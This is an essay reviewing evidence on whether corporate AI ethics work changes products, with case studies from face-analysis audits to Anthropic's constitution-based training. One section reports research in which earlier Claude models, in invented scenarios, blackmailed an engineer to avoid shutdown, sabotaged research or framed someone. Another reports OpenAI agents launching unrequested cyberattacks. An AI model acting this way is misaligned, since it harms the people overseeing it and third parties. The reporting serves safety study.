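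If the main obstacles are procedures, a company can require earlier reviews and give the reviewers more power. These changes may not help if the main obstacles are beliefs, because staff could complete the new review as one more engineering task and carry on as before.

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight companies, several of which already had formal reviews. One scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, was assigned to a major launch three months before the release date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Across the eight companies, ethics staff had much more say in finding and measuring problems than in fixing them. Measuring a problem has little effect on the product team, but fixing it may delay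 the launch or remove a feature the team wants to sell.

The interview studies agree that product teams make the final decision and work to short deadlines, and that ethics staff depend on personal relationships and friendly executives. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were fully independent, because the field is small, researchers found many participants through referrals, and Ahlawat and colleagues took their view of ethics staff as internal "entrepreneurs" partly from Ali and colleagues.

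However, a much larger body of research supports the same conclusion. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the 2026 review, covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies, and in studies from 2024 and 2025 staff still complained that they had time only for superficial checks.

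The review also found improvement. Before 2023, most studies described fairness testing as something a few enthusiasts did when they could. Later ones describe regular in-house tests, specialist jobs and, at some companies, performance targets for documenting models. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously by 2023. Their answers are better evidence of change than a comparison of separate studies, which may have covered different kinds of company.

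### What helped, and what it cost

Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that could persuade a product team. The strongest was that the law required a change. One participant said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of executive disagreement. Another was that the change would improve the product. "Kate", whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. The third was that the company faced a crisis. During elections or public unrest, companies gave ethics staff more control, and some of the emergency work continued afterwards. For example, one engineer's method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content grew into a broader project.

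Making ethics work routine also helped. At companies with established programmes, the ethics review was one of several that a team had to pass before release, so ethics staff didn't have to persuade teams to take part. Some ethics staff built fairness measures into the software that engineers use to compare two versions of a product, so engineers could see how a change affected both fairness and business metrics. Others agreed joint targets with product teams. Reviews and joint targets needed backing from senior leaders, but each product team could decide for itself whether to adopt the technical tools.

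Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. The narrowing helped ethics staff get money and be heard. Some companies set up whole teams to document models or deliver advertisements more fairly because laws required it or soon might. Many of the staff also sincerely believed that an ethical product is largely one that works properly for everybody, so they were not just being tactical.

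The approach works poorly when fairness conflicts with product goals and no law applies. A product manager who worked on fairness said it was virtually impossible to get the work done in such cases. At some companies, the move to legal compliance left too few people to work on explaining AI decisions or giving users more control.

Small groups also lose out, because product teams judge a fix by how many users it affects. A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a speech recogniser fails 5% of the time for most users but 35% of the time for people with a particular accent, who make up 1% of users. If everyone uses it equally often, the overall failure rate is

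0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 35% = 5.3%.

Removing the whole disparity would improve the headline figure by only 0.3 percentage points. An engineer would probably improve it more by cutting the failure rate for everyone else by half a percentage point.

Teams in a hurry also tend to choose crude fixes. One company rushed out a list of blocked terms before publicly demonstrating new products, and the list broke other systems. Elsewhere in the study, a participant warned that blocking terms for social identities can erase the groups they refer to.

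Perhaps the largest loss is the option not to build something. Several people told Ali and colleagues about problems where the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted employees, oversight committees and board members to be able to veto a system. Ethics staff can't easily argue for a veto on grounds of product quality, because that argument depends on promising the team a better product.

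Not all ethics staff want a veto. One scientist was frustrated when teams cut corners to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide because they also have to weigh cost and the benefit to users. This is reasonable if product managers have good information and some incentive to care about people who are not customers, but the interviews suggest that they often lack that incentive.

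### How far to trust the interviews

Almost everyone in these studies worked on ethics. They know when a product team rejected their advice, but they are not neutral judges of whether the advice was worth a delay. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six people are too few to represent an industry, but their answers raise the possibility that many product managers never receive any ethics advice to reject. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also notes that research has concentrated on "champions" of responsible AI. What helps champions may not work for colleagues who run into ethical problems without looking for them.

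Confidentiality agreements could bias the findings in either direction, because the people who stayed silent may have had the worst stories, or may have known about products that their companies quietly fixed or dropped. Much of the research also leaves out the companies that now matter most. The 2026 review found few studies of generative AI and called for research inside developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

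Small samples are better for showing that an obstacle exists than for showing how common it is. None of the three interview studies counted how many recommendations product teams accepted. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that the organisation did not carry out. That 80% would include an auditor who had only one recommendation out of fifty ignored, so the figure doesn't show how often organisations ignore recommendations.

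Companies could produce a better number themselves. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest tracking how often a company approves a product update that exceeds the limit on a bias measure. Dividing those approvals by the total number of updates that exceeded the limit would give the share of warnings the company overrides.

### What companies advertise and disclose

Job advertisements and company reports cover far more companies than interviews can, but they show what companies say rather than what they do. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched AI-related advertisements in 22 countries, not including China, for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". On average, 0.9% of these advertisements contained such a phrase in the year to March 2025, up from almost none in 2019. The share was 1.7% in the Netherlands, 1.2% in the United Kingdom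 and 1% in the United States.

This figure counts advertisements that mention responsible AI, so it is not the share of AI jobs in ethics. Some advertisements may only mention it in a sentence about company values, and the search terms cover safety teams as well as ethics groups. Among American AI advertisements, those for legal jobs mentioned responsible AI most often, at 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for banking and finance and 2.3% for research and development. Much of the demand may therefore be for people who can keep a company within the law.

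Hiring Lab nevertheless found no link between the strength of a country's AI regulation and the share of its AI job advertisements that mention responsible AI. This is compatible with the interviews, in which the law was the best argument available to ethics staff. Multinational companies often publish similar advertisements everywhere, and a law can give existing staff more influence without creating new jobs.

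Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) reports the first results of the AI Company Data Initiative, which examined 2,972 companies worldwide.

| What the company discloses | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
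| Use of a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |
| A register of its AI models | 2.7% |

The share of companies reporting each item falls as the items move from general statements towards daily practice, which is what decoupling would produce. But companies also have more reason to announce a strategy than to disclose that they keep a list of their models, and this could produce much of the same pattern. The researchers used a language model to read annual reports, websites and policies, and it recorded a practice only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. A company with no ethics committee on record may still have such a committee under another name.

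Besides 355 information technology companies, the sample also includes many from other sectors, such as 338 that produce materials and 328 utilities. Information technology companies were much more likely than energy companies to cite a formal framework (26.6% against 2.9%). The overall figures are a fair guide to what large companies in general disclose, but probably understate what technology companies disclose.

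### Do security and privacy staff have the same trouble?

Many of these obstacles would face anyone whose job is to slow or change someone else's product. Earlier research summarised by Ahlawat and colleagues found that security, privacy and user-experience staff also lacked authority over products. They too presented their concerns as business risks or quality problems, and relied on sympathetic colleagues in product teams. They secured individual changes but struggled to change how teams made decisions. There is less evidence on accessibility staff, who make products usable by people with disabilities, but one of Ahlawat's participants listed accessibility reviews alongside privacy and security reviews as a normal step before release at their company.

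Many of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed saw security and privacy as examples to follow, because both had formal checks. But both fields have advantages that ethics lacks. Engineers usually agree that a stolen password database is a fault, but may disagree about which measure of fairness a lending model should satisfy. Privacy staff can also point to laws with large fines.

Even so, the history of privacy suggests that formal status is not enough to let ethics staff change products. The scholar Waldman, whose work Ahlawat and colleagues discuss, argues that companies' structures constrain privacy staff so tightly that their work ends up serving data collection. For instance, one of the GDPR's six justifications for processing personal data is a company's "legitimate interests", a term the law barely defines, so the company's own lawyers interpret it first. Courts and regulators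 may later accept the resulting paperwork as a sign of compliance.

The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that companies put launches ahead of most internal objections than that they give ethics especially low priority. A fair test would compare how often product teams at the same company accept ethics, security and privacy recommendations that would cause similar delays.

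## When has ethics work changed what companies do?

Companies don't publish the share of ethics recommendations that their product teams accept, so the best evidence that ethics work can change a product comes from individual cases. Published ethics research clearly contributed to changes in face analysis software, the documents that accompany AI models, and Twitter's photo previews. Other well-known changes had different main causes. Google gave up a military contract because its employees protested, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed a training run in 2026 because its chief executive was worried about safety. These cases are famous because something changed, so they are poor evidence of how often ethics work succeeds.

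### An audit of face analysis software

In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++, sold them to software developers. Existing sets of test photographs were a poor check on such products because about 80% or more of the people in them had lighter skin. So for *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and they called the first three types "lighter" and the rest "darker".

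The products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but they misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. To check whether this was because the Nordic parliaments had published better photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there about men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

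The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, before publication, much as security researchers warn a company about a software flaw. The *New York Times* reported the results in February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at the FAccT conference two weeks later. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days, and Face++ after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

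| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, spring 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

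Among the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test set, Microsoft's errors fell from about 56 to four, and IBM's from 94 to 46. The three named companies' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Making the products fairer had made them more accurate, and product teams accept that kind of change most easily.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Face analysis was improving quickly in these years, and some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos doesn't show how much. Nobody had tested those two on the same photographs in 2017, so they may have started out less accurate and improved just as fast. The researchers also didn't pick them at random, but chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

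Darker-skinned women gained most and lighter-skinned men hardly at all. This is not good evidence that the companies aimed at the fault the audit found, because the error rate for lighter-skinned men was already close to zero and had almost no room to fall.

What the companies did and wrote is better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Amazon's case is somewhat like a second experiment, because it updated its product after the 2019 follow-up named it. *Saving Face* (2020), by Raji, Gebru and colleagues, tested several companies' products on photographs of celebrities. By then, Amazon and Microsoft both had smaller gaps between groups in classifying gender than in any other task. In guessing age, which neither audit had tested, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was still about 29 percentage points at each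 company. General progress in the technology should have helped with age as well. Age is harder to guess, so the two tasks aren't perfectly comparable, but the difference suggests that the companies were mainly fixing what outsiders had measured.

The audits very probably caused the fixes, or at least made them happen sooner. *Gender Shades* is the strongest case of ethics research changing commercial products, partly because researchers later measured the result. The work also came partly from inside one of the companies it tested, since the paper lists Gebru's employer as Microsoft Research. Gebru then moved to Google.

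The fixes were narrow, though. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, against the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found, because IBM counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. It also tried to broaden its training data with photographs from Flickr, but the people in them had never agreed to help build face recognition. In 2019, a study of 189 face-matching algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency, found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if they were Black or Asian than if they were white. For someone the police have arrested by mistake, errors in matching faces matter more than errors in guessing gender.

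Better accuracy did not settle whether police should use face recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a federal law governed the technology. By then campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* in letters to companies and regulators for two years, so the research had helped make the case for these decisions. The timing suggests that the immediate cause was the mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

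### Model cards

Google's ethics group came up with the model card, the most widely copied idea from company research in this field. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at FAccT in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. It describes what the model is for, which uses to avoid, how its developers tested it, and how accurate it is for different groups of people, including combinations of age and sex such as older women. One of the paper's examples is a card for a program that detects smiles.

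Google published cards for two of its own cloud products later that year. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, made the card each model's front page, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now release much longer documents of the same kind, often called system cards. The research's influence on practice is unusually easy to trace here because companies adopted the paper's format and even its name.

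It is harder to establish how much the cards change the models themselves. To report accuracy by group, a developer must first measure it, and may then find a fault worth fixing, but developers can also leave that part blank. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face and found that people filled in the section on training most consistently and often skipped those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. In a clear case of decoupling, Google itself released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a card in March 2025, and published one some weeks later after outsiders complained. The EU's AI Act now requires some similar documentation from developers of general-purpose models, which should make it harder to skip.

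### Twitter's photo previews

From 2018, Twitter used machine learning to crop large photos so that the preview showed the part people were likely to look at first. In September 2020, users posted pictures containing one white and one Black face, and found that the preview often showed the white one. Twitter said its tests before launch had found no racial or gender bias, but within two weeks it promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

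Three of its researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, then studied the problem systematically in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined photographs of two people and recorded which person the software chose. The results differed from an even split by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. These differences are modest, and smaller than some of the users' examples had suggested.

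The paper also shows how a small bias becomes a large one. The software scored every point in a picture by how much attention it would attract, then cropped around the highest. If one face scored 0.81 and another 0.80, the software would choose the first every time. The researchers recommended removing the feature rather than adjusting the scores until the software chose each group equally often, because an even split would still leave people with no say in how their own pictures appeared.

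Twitter began showing whole photographs on phones in May 2021, the month it published the study. Rumman Chowdhury, who led its ethics group and had reviewed the paper, wrote that people rather than algorithms should decide how to crop an image.

The study deserves only part of the credit, because users complained first and Twitter had announced its change of direction about seven months before publication. But complaints alone might well have led Twitter only to retrain the cropping program and again assure users that it had passed its tests. The study better explains why Twitter largely abandoned automatic cropping than why it acted at all. The change was also easy to make, because no large source of revenue depended on the previews and users could see the benefit immediately. Ethics staff elsewhere have had much less success in recommending that a company drop a feature.

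### Microsoft withdraws emotion recognition

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would stop selling software meant to read people's emotions from their faces. It closed the software to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Microsoft said experts inside and outside the company had pointed to privacy concerns, the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, and the difficulty of applying such judgements across cultures and situations.

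The outside research was mostly psychology. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and that people often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A program can therefore recognise a scowl perfectly and still be wrong about the person's mood. Microsoft's ethics staff applied this finding to the product as part of a new company-wide standard, which requires evidence that a system does what its seller claims. Ethics work influenced the company in this case, but more through internal review than through papers at ethics conferences.

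Microsoft withdrew several other features at the same time, including the gender classification that *Gender Shades* had tested. By 2018 that feature had made almost no mistakes on the audit's photographs, so accuracy can hardly have been the only reason for dropping it. *Saving Face* had argued that classifying people by gender can harm them even when the software is correct, for instance by making it easier to treat them differently. It isn't clear whether that paper influenced Microsoft, but the company had at least begun to consider whether it should sell the feature, rather than only how well it worked.

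Regulation may have been a large part of the reason Microsoft withdrew the features. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with special rules for emotion recognition, and the final law bans most uses of it in workplaces and schools. A company that expected this might have withdrawn the product for legal reasons alone. Microsoft also didn't reveal how much the features earned, so we don't know whether it gave up anything valuable. It kept some of them for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

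### Google's employees and Project Maven

Google's best-known ethical commitment came from a staff protest. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Most employees learned of it in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Several hundred academics supported the employees in a separate letter.

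On 1 June 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Six days later, Pichai published a set of AI principles. They set out seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue. One was weapons, and another was surveillance that violates international norms. Google said it would continue to work with the armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity and search and rescue.

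Ethics research played a small part in this. Some of the academics who wrote in support studied autonomous weapons, and the letter writers used their arguments, but Google hadn't commissioned a study that concluded the project was wrong. It changed course because many engineers it needed objected publicly. The contract was also small. Managers told staff it was worth about $9 million, although leaked internal emails showed they hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year.

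The principles had some effect after the protest ended. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It added that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may have been only part of the reason, or a way to protect its image while leaving a competition it expected to lose. Project Maven continued with other contractors.

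### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025, Google removed the list of things it would not do. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but no longer rules out weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

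Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. Nothing in the original document made it difficult to remove. Google wrote it, interpreted it and decided when it no longer applied, which is more or less what Munn meant by calling such principles toothless. The staff whose protests had forced Google to adopt the pledge in 2018 were also in a weaker position. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Demand for military AI had also grown, and Google's competitors were supplying it.

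The pledge still had some value. For several years, staff and journalists could judge Google's contracts against it, and its removal was news around the world. A company that had never made the promise could have signed the same contracts without anyone noticing a change.

The other changes have lasted longer mainly because the companies had little to gain by reversing them, and sincerity had little to do with it. Microsoft would gain nothing by making its software worse at recognising darker-skinned women again, and Twitter had little reason to bring back a cropping program that its users disliked. The weapons pledge, by contrast, cost Google potential revenue every year, and the cost rose as military budgets for AI grew. Such a commitment probably needs continuing pressure from a law, a contract with an outside party or a workforce willing to leave, for example. The same conflict continued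 after Google had settled it for itself, as Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models shows.

### A constitution as training material

Anthropic uses its written principles, which it calls a constitution, to train its AI models, whereas companies usually publish their principles on a website and rely on employees to apply them. In the first version of the method, published in 2022, a model wrote an answer, criticised it against a short principle and revised it, and the company trained the model on the revisions. In a second stage, the model's own judgements of which answers better fitted the principles replaced many human ratings. The constitution published in January 2026 is far longer and reads more like an essay. It describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and gives reasons for them. Amanda Askell, a philosopher,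 was its main author.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, including Askell, tested whether this sort of writing improves behaviour. They started from Anthropic's finding that an earlier generation of Claude models, acting on their own in invented scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the main model in the experiments, did something of this kind 22% of the time on average.

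The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios. These examples, which totaled 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then changed the examples so that the AI also explained its reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

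The most efficient training data was quite different from the test. The team wrote conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of bad behaviour, which suggests it had learned something more general than how to pass one test.

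To make these conversations, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a dilemma for each one, then draft a reply. Claude then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section better. When the researchers left out this last step, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

That is striking, but in this step Claude both gets a second attempt at its answer and has the constitution in front of it. Separating the two effects would require a version in which Claude revises without the constitution, and ideally another in which it uses a different ethical text. The same question arises with another experiment. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement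 lasted through later stages of training. The researchers think any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

The team also acknowledges that the scenarios are fictional and cover a small part of what could go wrong. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the methods may work less well on more capable ones. The team does not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. A model could also give different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and its own, so it had not fully taken on the character in the constitution.

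A model can score low on a test for misbehavior and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so the work did change a widely used product. However, it is safety research, meant to stop a model from acting against its developers' intentions, and its tests don't measure whether Claude serves some groups of people worse than others. The ethics it draws on is mostly philosophical writing about character and good reasons. The work partly answers Munn, because principles in the training data can affect the product without a product manager's agreement. But Anthropic still writes the document and can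 rewrite it, as Google did with its principles.

### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The main aims were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment projects, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

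The decision followed from Amodei's own view of the risks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which might outrun anyone's ability to control it. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei considered the attacks a warning to the whole industry and added that milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic too. Both reasons come from safety research and experience with safety failures. Research on fairness or privacy doesn't appear to have played any part.

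Employees may have influenced the decision as well. By July 2026, 1,386 people who worked at leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. Unlike the Google staff of 2018, they weren't demanding that their own employers give something up. The statement stressed how hard it is for one company to slow down alone. Amodei adopted the statement's phrase, and then had his company slow down a little on its own.

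Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thought its model's estimate was probably a little too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

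These two judgements are compatible, because a company can lose six weeks of its lead over competitors while the world gains only a few days. Lifland's figure also leaves out Amodei's stated purpose for the delay, which was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. The delay could be worth much more than three days if the extra 100 people find a serious flaw in how Anthropic trains its models, though it may be worth less than the announcement suggested if they find nothing.

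Lifland was more hopeful about another of Amodei's promises. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. The group estimated that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

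The announcement also had obvious value for Anthropic's reputation. It came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, and in the same essay Amodei proposed legislation that would bind its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Amodei, describes the company's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". Anthropic could want to influence lawmakers and still be sincere about the delay, and giving up weeks in a close race to impress them is a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay. But the delay was voluntary, and the same executives could decide not to delay the next model.

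## Does ethics work pay?

Ahmed and Jia describe several practical reasons for executives to see ethics work as a distraction from business. Ethics staff need salaries, and their reviews can send a product back for rework while a competitor launches. Principles can rule out profitable customers. Making public promises also invites criticism that they are hollow. When Amazon helped fund a US government AI research programme, one academic asked why its logo should appear on a call for $7.6 million of research when the company earned billions from unfair AI.

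These costs matter most when only one company bears them. A company that voluntarily tests a chatbot for six months may lose the market to a less careful one, but if every developer has to do the same, none of them falls behind. This is presumably part of why Amodei wants legislation that would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

Ahmed and Jia report these as companies' concerns and put figures on few of them. The largest figure is the $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that Google stopped competing for in 2018. Google didn't lose that amount, since it might not have won, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal fight between Amazon and Microsoft, which had won it. In December 2022 the Pentagon shared a replacement worth up to $9 billion among four companies, including Google.

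### Google's late chatbot

Google's delay in releasing a chatbot is a better example of how caution can set a company back. Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a more capable successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public release. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives turned them down, saying at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google did not open its own chatbot, Bard, to the public until March 2023.

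Ahmed and Jia treat this as a case of a company losing its early lead because of ethical concerns. The delay certainly cost Google some money. In 2024 it reportedly spent $2.7 billion on a deal to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues.

Ethics was only one of Google's reasons to wait, and perhaps not the main one. Google earned about $162 billion from search advertising in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links and ads. It was also expensive to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in early 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be, either. The demand for ChatGPT surprised even OpenAI, which had released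 it as a "research preview".

Google also had more to lose from a bad answer than OpenAI did. Ahmed and Jia note that observers hold large technology companies to a stricter standard than start-ups. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew the public demo after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. The public was delighted with ChatGPT even though it also invented facts. A large company might reasonably have concluded from Galactica that it should wait to release a chatbot, even if it cared about ethics only for the sake of its reputation.

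Microsoft's behaviour is further evidence against a purely ethical explanation for Google's later chatbot launch. Microsoft's responsible AI programme was at least as elaborate as Google's, with a company-wide standard and a team that reviewed sensitive products, but it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, before Google released one. Microsoft had a small share of the search market, so it had much less advertising revenue at risk.

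The delay did not do Google obvious lasting damage. Alphabet's revenue grew from $283 billion in 2022 to $350 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster if Google had launched first, but nobody can observe that. Some of the caution also looks sensible in hindsight. The product that Google's executives had been reluctant to release in 2021 was not very different from Character.AI's chatbots. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of those chatbots sued Character.AI and Google, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

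### Do customers prefer responsible AI?

Ethics work could bring in money most directly by leading customers to choose a product because of it. Acar, Wiertz and Ghosh tested this in experiments with 3,268 consumers, whose stated choices favoured responsible AI. Experiments help isolate the effect because researchers control how the products differ. It is hard to tell from ordinary sales data why customers chose a product, since a company with a careful AI team may also have better engineers and a bigger advertising budget.

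However, such experiments measure what people say they would choose, and nobody has to pay more or give up a product they already use. The descriptions also draw attention to features that most customers would never see, since few people read a privacy policy before they download an app. In a 2017 study of privacy, Athey, Catalini and Tucker found that MIT students readily handed over their friends' email addresses in return for pizza, including students who had said they cared about privacy. People may well have a similarly real preference for responsible AI but give it up for a little convenience.

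Company officials also think ethics work benefits their companies. In early 2023, researchers at Ohio State University emailed a survey to people they had identified as data governance officials at American companies, and 75 completed it. Grabmeier (2024), in *Responsible AI practices help companies create value*, reports that nearly 40% said their company got "a lot" or "a great deal" of value from managing AI responsibly. Another 38% said it got a moderate amount, and none said it got no value. They ranked better product quality as the largest benefit, above lower legal risk.

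This surprised Dennis Hirsch, one of the survey's leaders. It also differs from the interview studies, where a legal requirement was the argument most likely to persuade a product team. Both findings can be true, because the most persuasive argument in a dispute about a launch date need not describe the greatest benefit over several years. Hirsch's preliminary explanation is that clear rules about AI let employees experiment with more confidence, as officials had told his programme in 2018 interviews.

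But the people who filled in the survey were mostly rating work that they or their colleagues were responsible for. Most also said their programmes were at an early stage, so some of the value they reported may have been value they only expected. "Nearly 40%" is about 30 people. The survey had no questions about sales, profits or how responsible AI had improved any product, and Hirsch warned that a wider sample of companies would give less optimistic results.

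### Earnings calls and patents

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, measured how much attention executives paid to responsible AI in quarterly conference calls, where they present their company's results and answer questions from financial analysts. They compiled a dictionary of 480 terms from 155 academic sources and 527 descriptions of company practice. They then used language-processing software to look for the subject in 2,452 call transcripts from 2011 to 2021, all from large American companies in the S&P 500 index.

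The researchers then compared this attention with the number of patents each company applied for in the following year and eventually received. They used 2,670 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies whose executives paid more attention to responsible AI obtained more patents, and the patents had more impact. This seemed to be partly because these companies invested more in staff with AI skills and because their innovation was less risky, which the researchers relate to steadier spending on research and development.

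None of this measures ethics research. Whether executives mention fairness on earnings calls doesn't reliably show whether their company has an ethics group, or how good it is. Patents don't measure profits, although Xiong and colleagues also used estimates of the patents' market value.

The more serious difficulty is telling what causes what. Suppose a manufacturer decides to invest heavily in AI. It will hire specialists and file more patents, and its executives will tell analysts about the plan, probably including how they will carry it out responsibly. Ethics talk and patents would rise together even if the talk had no effect. Counting the patents a year later doesn't solve this, because the decision to invest came before both.

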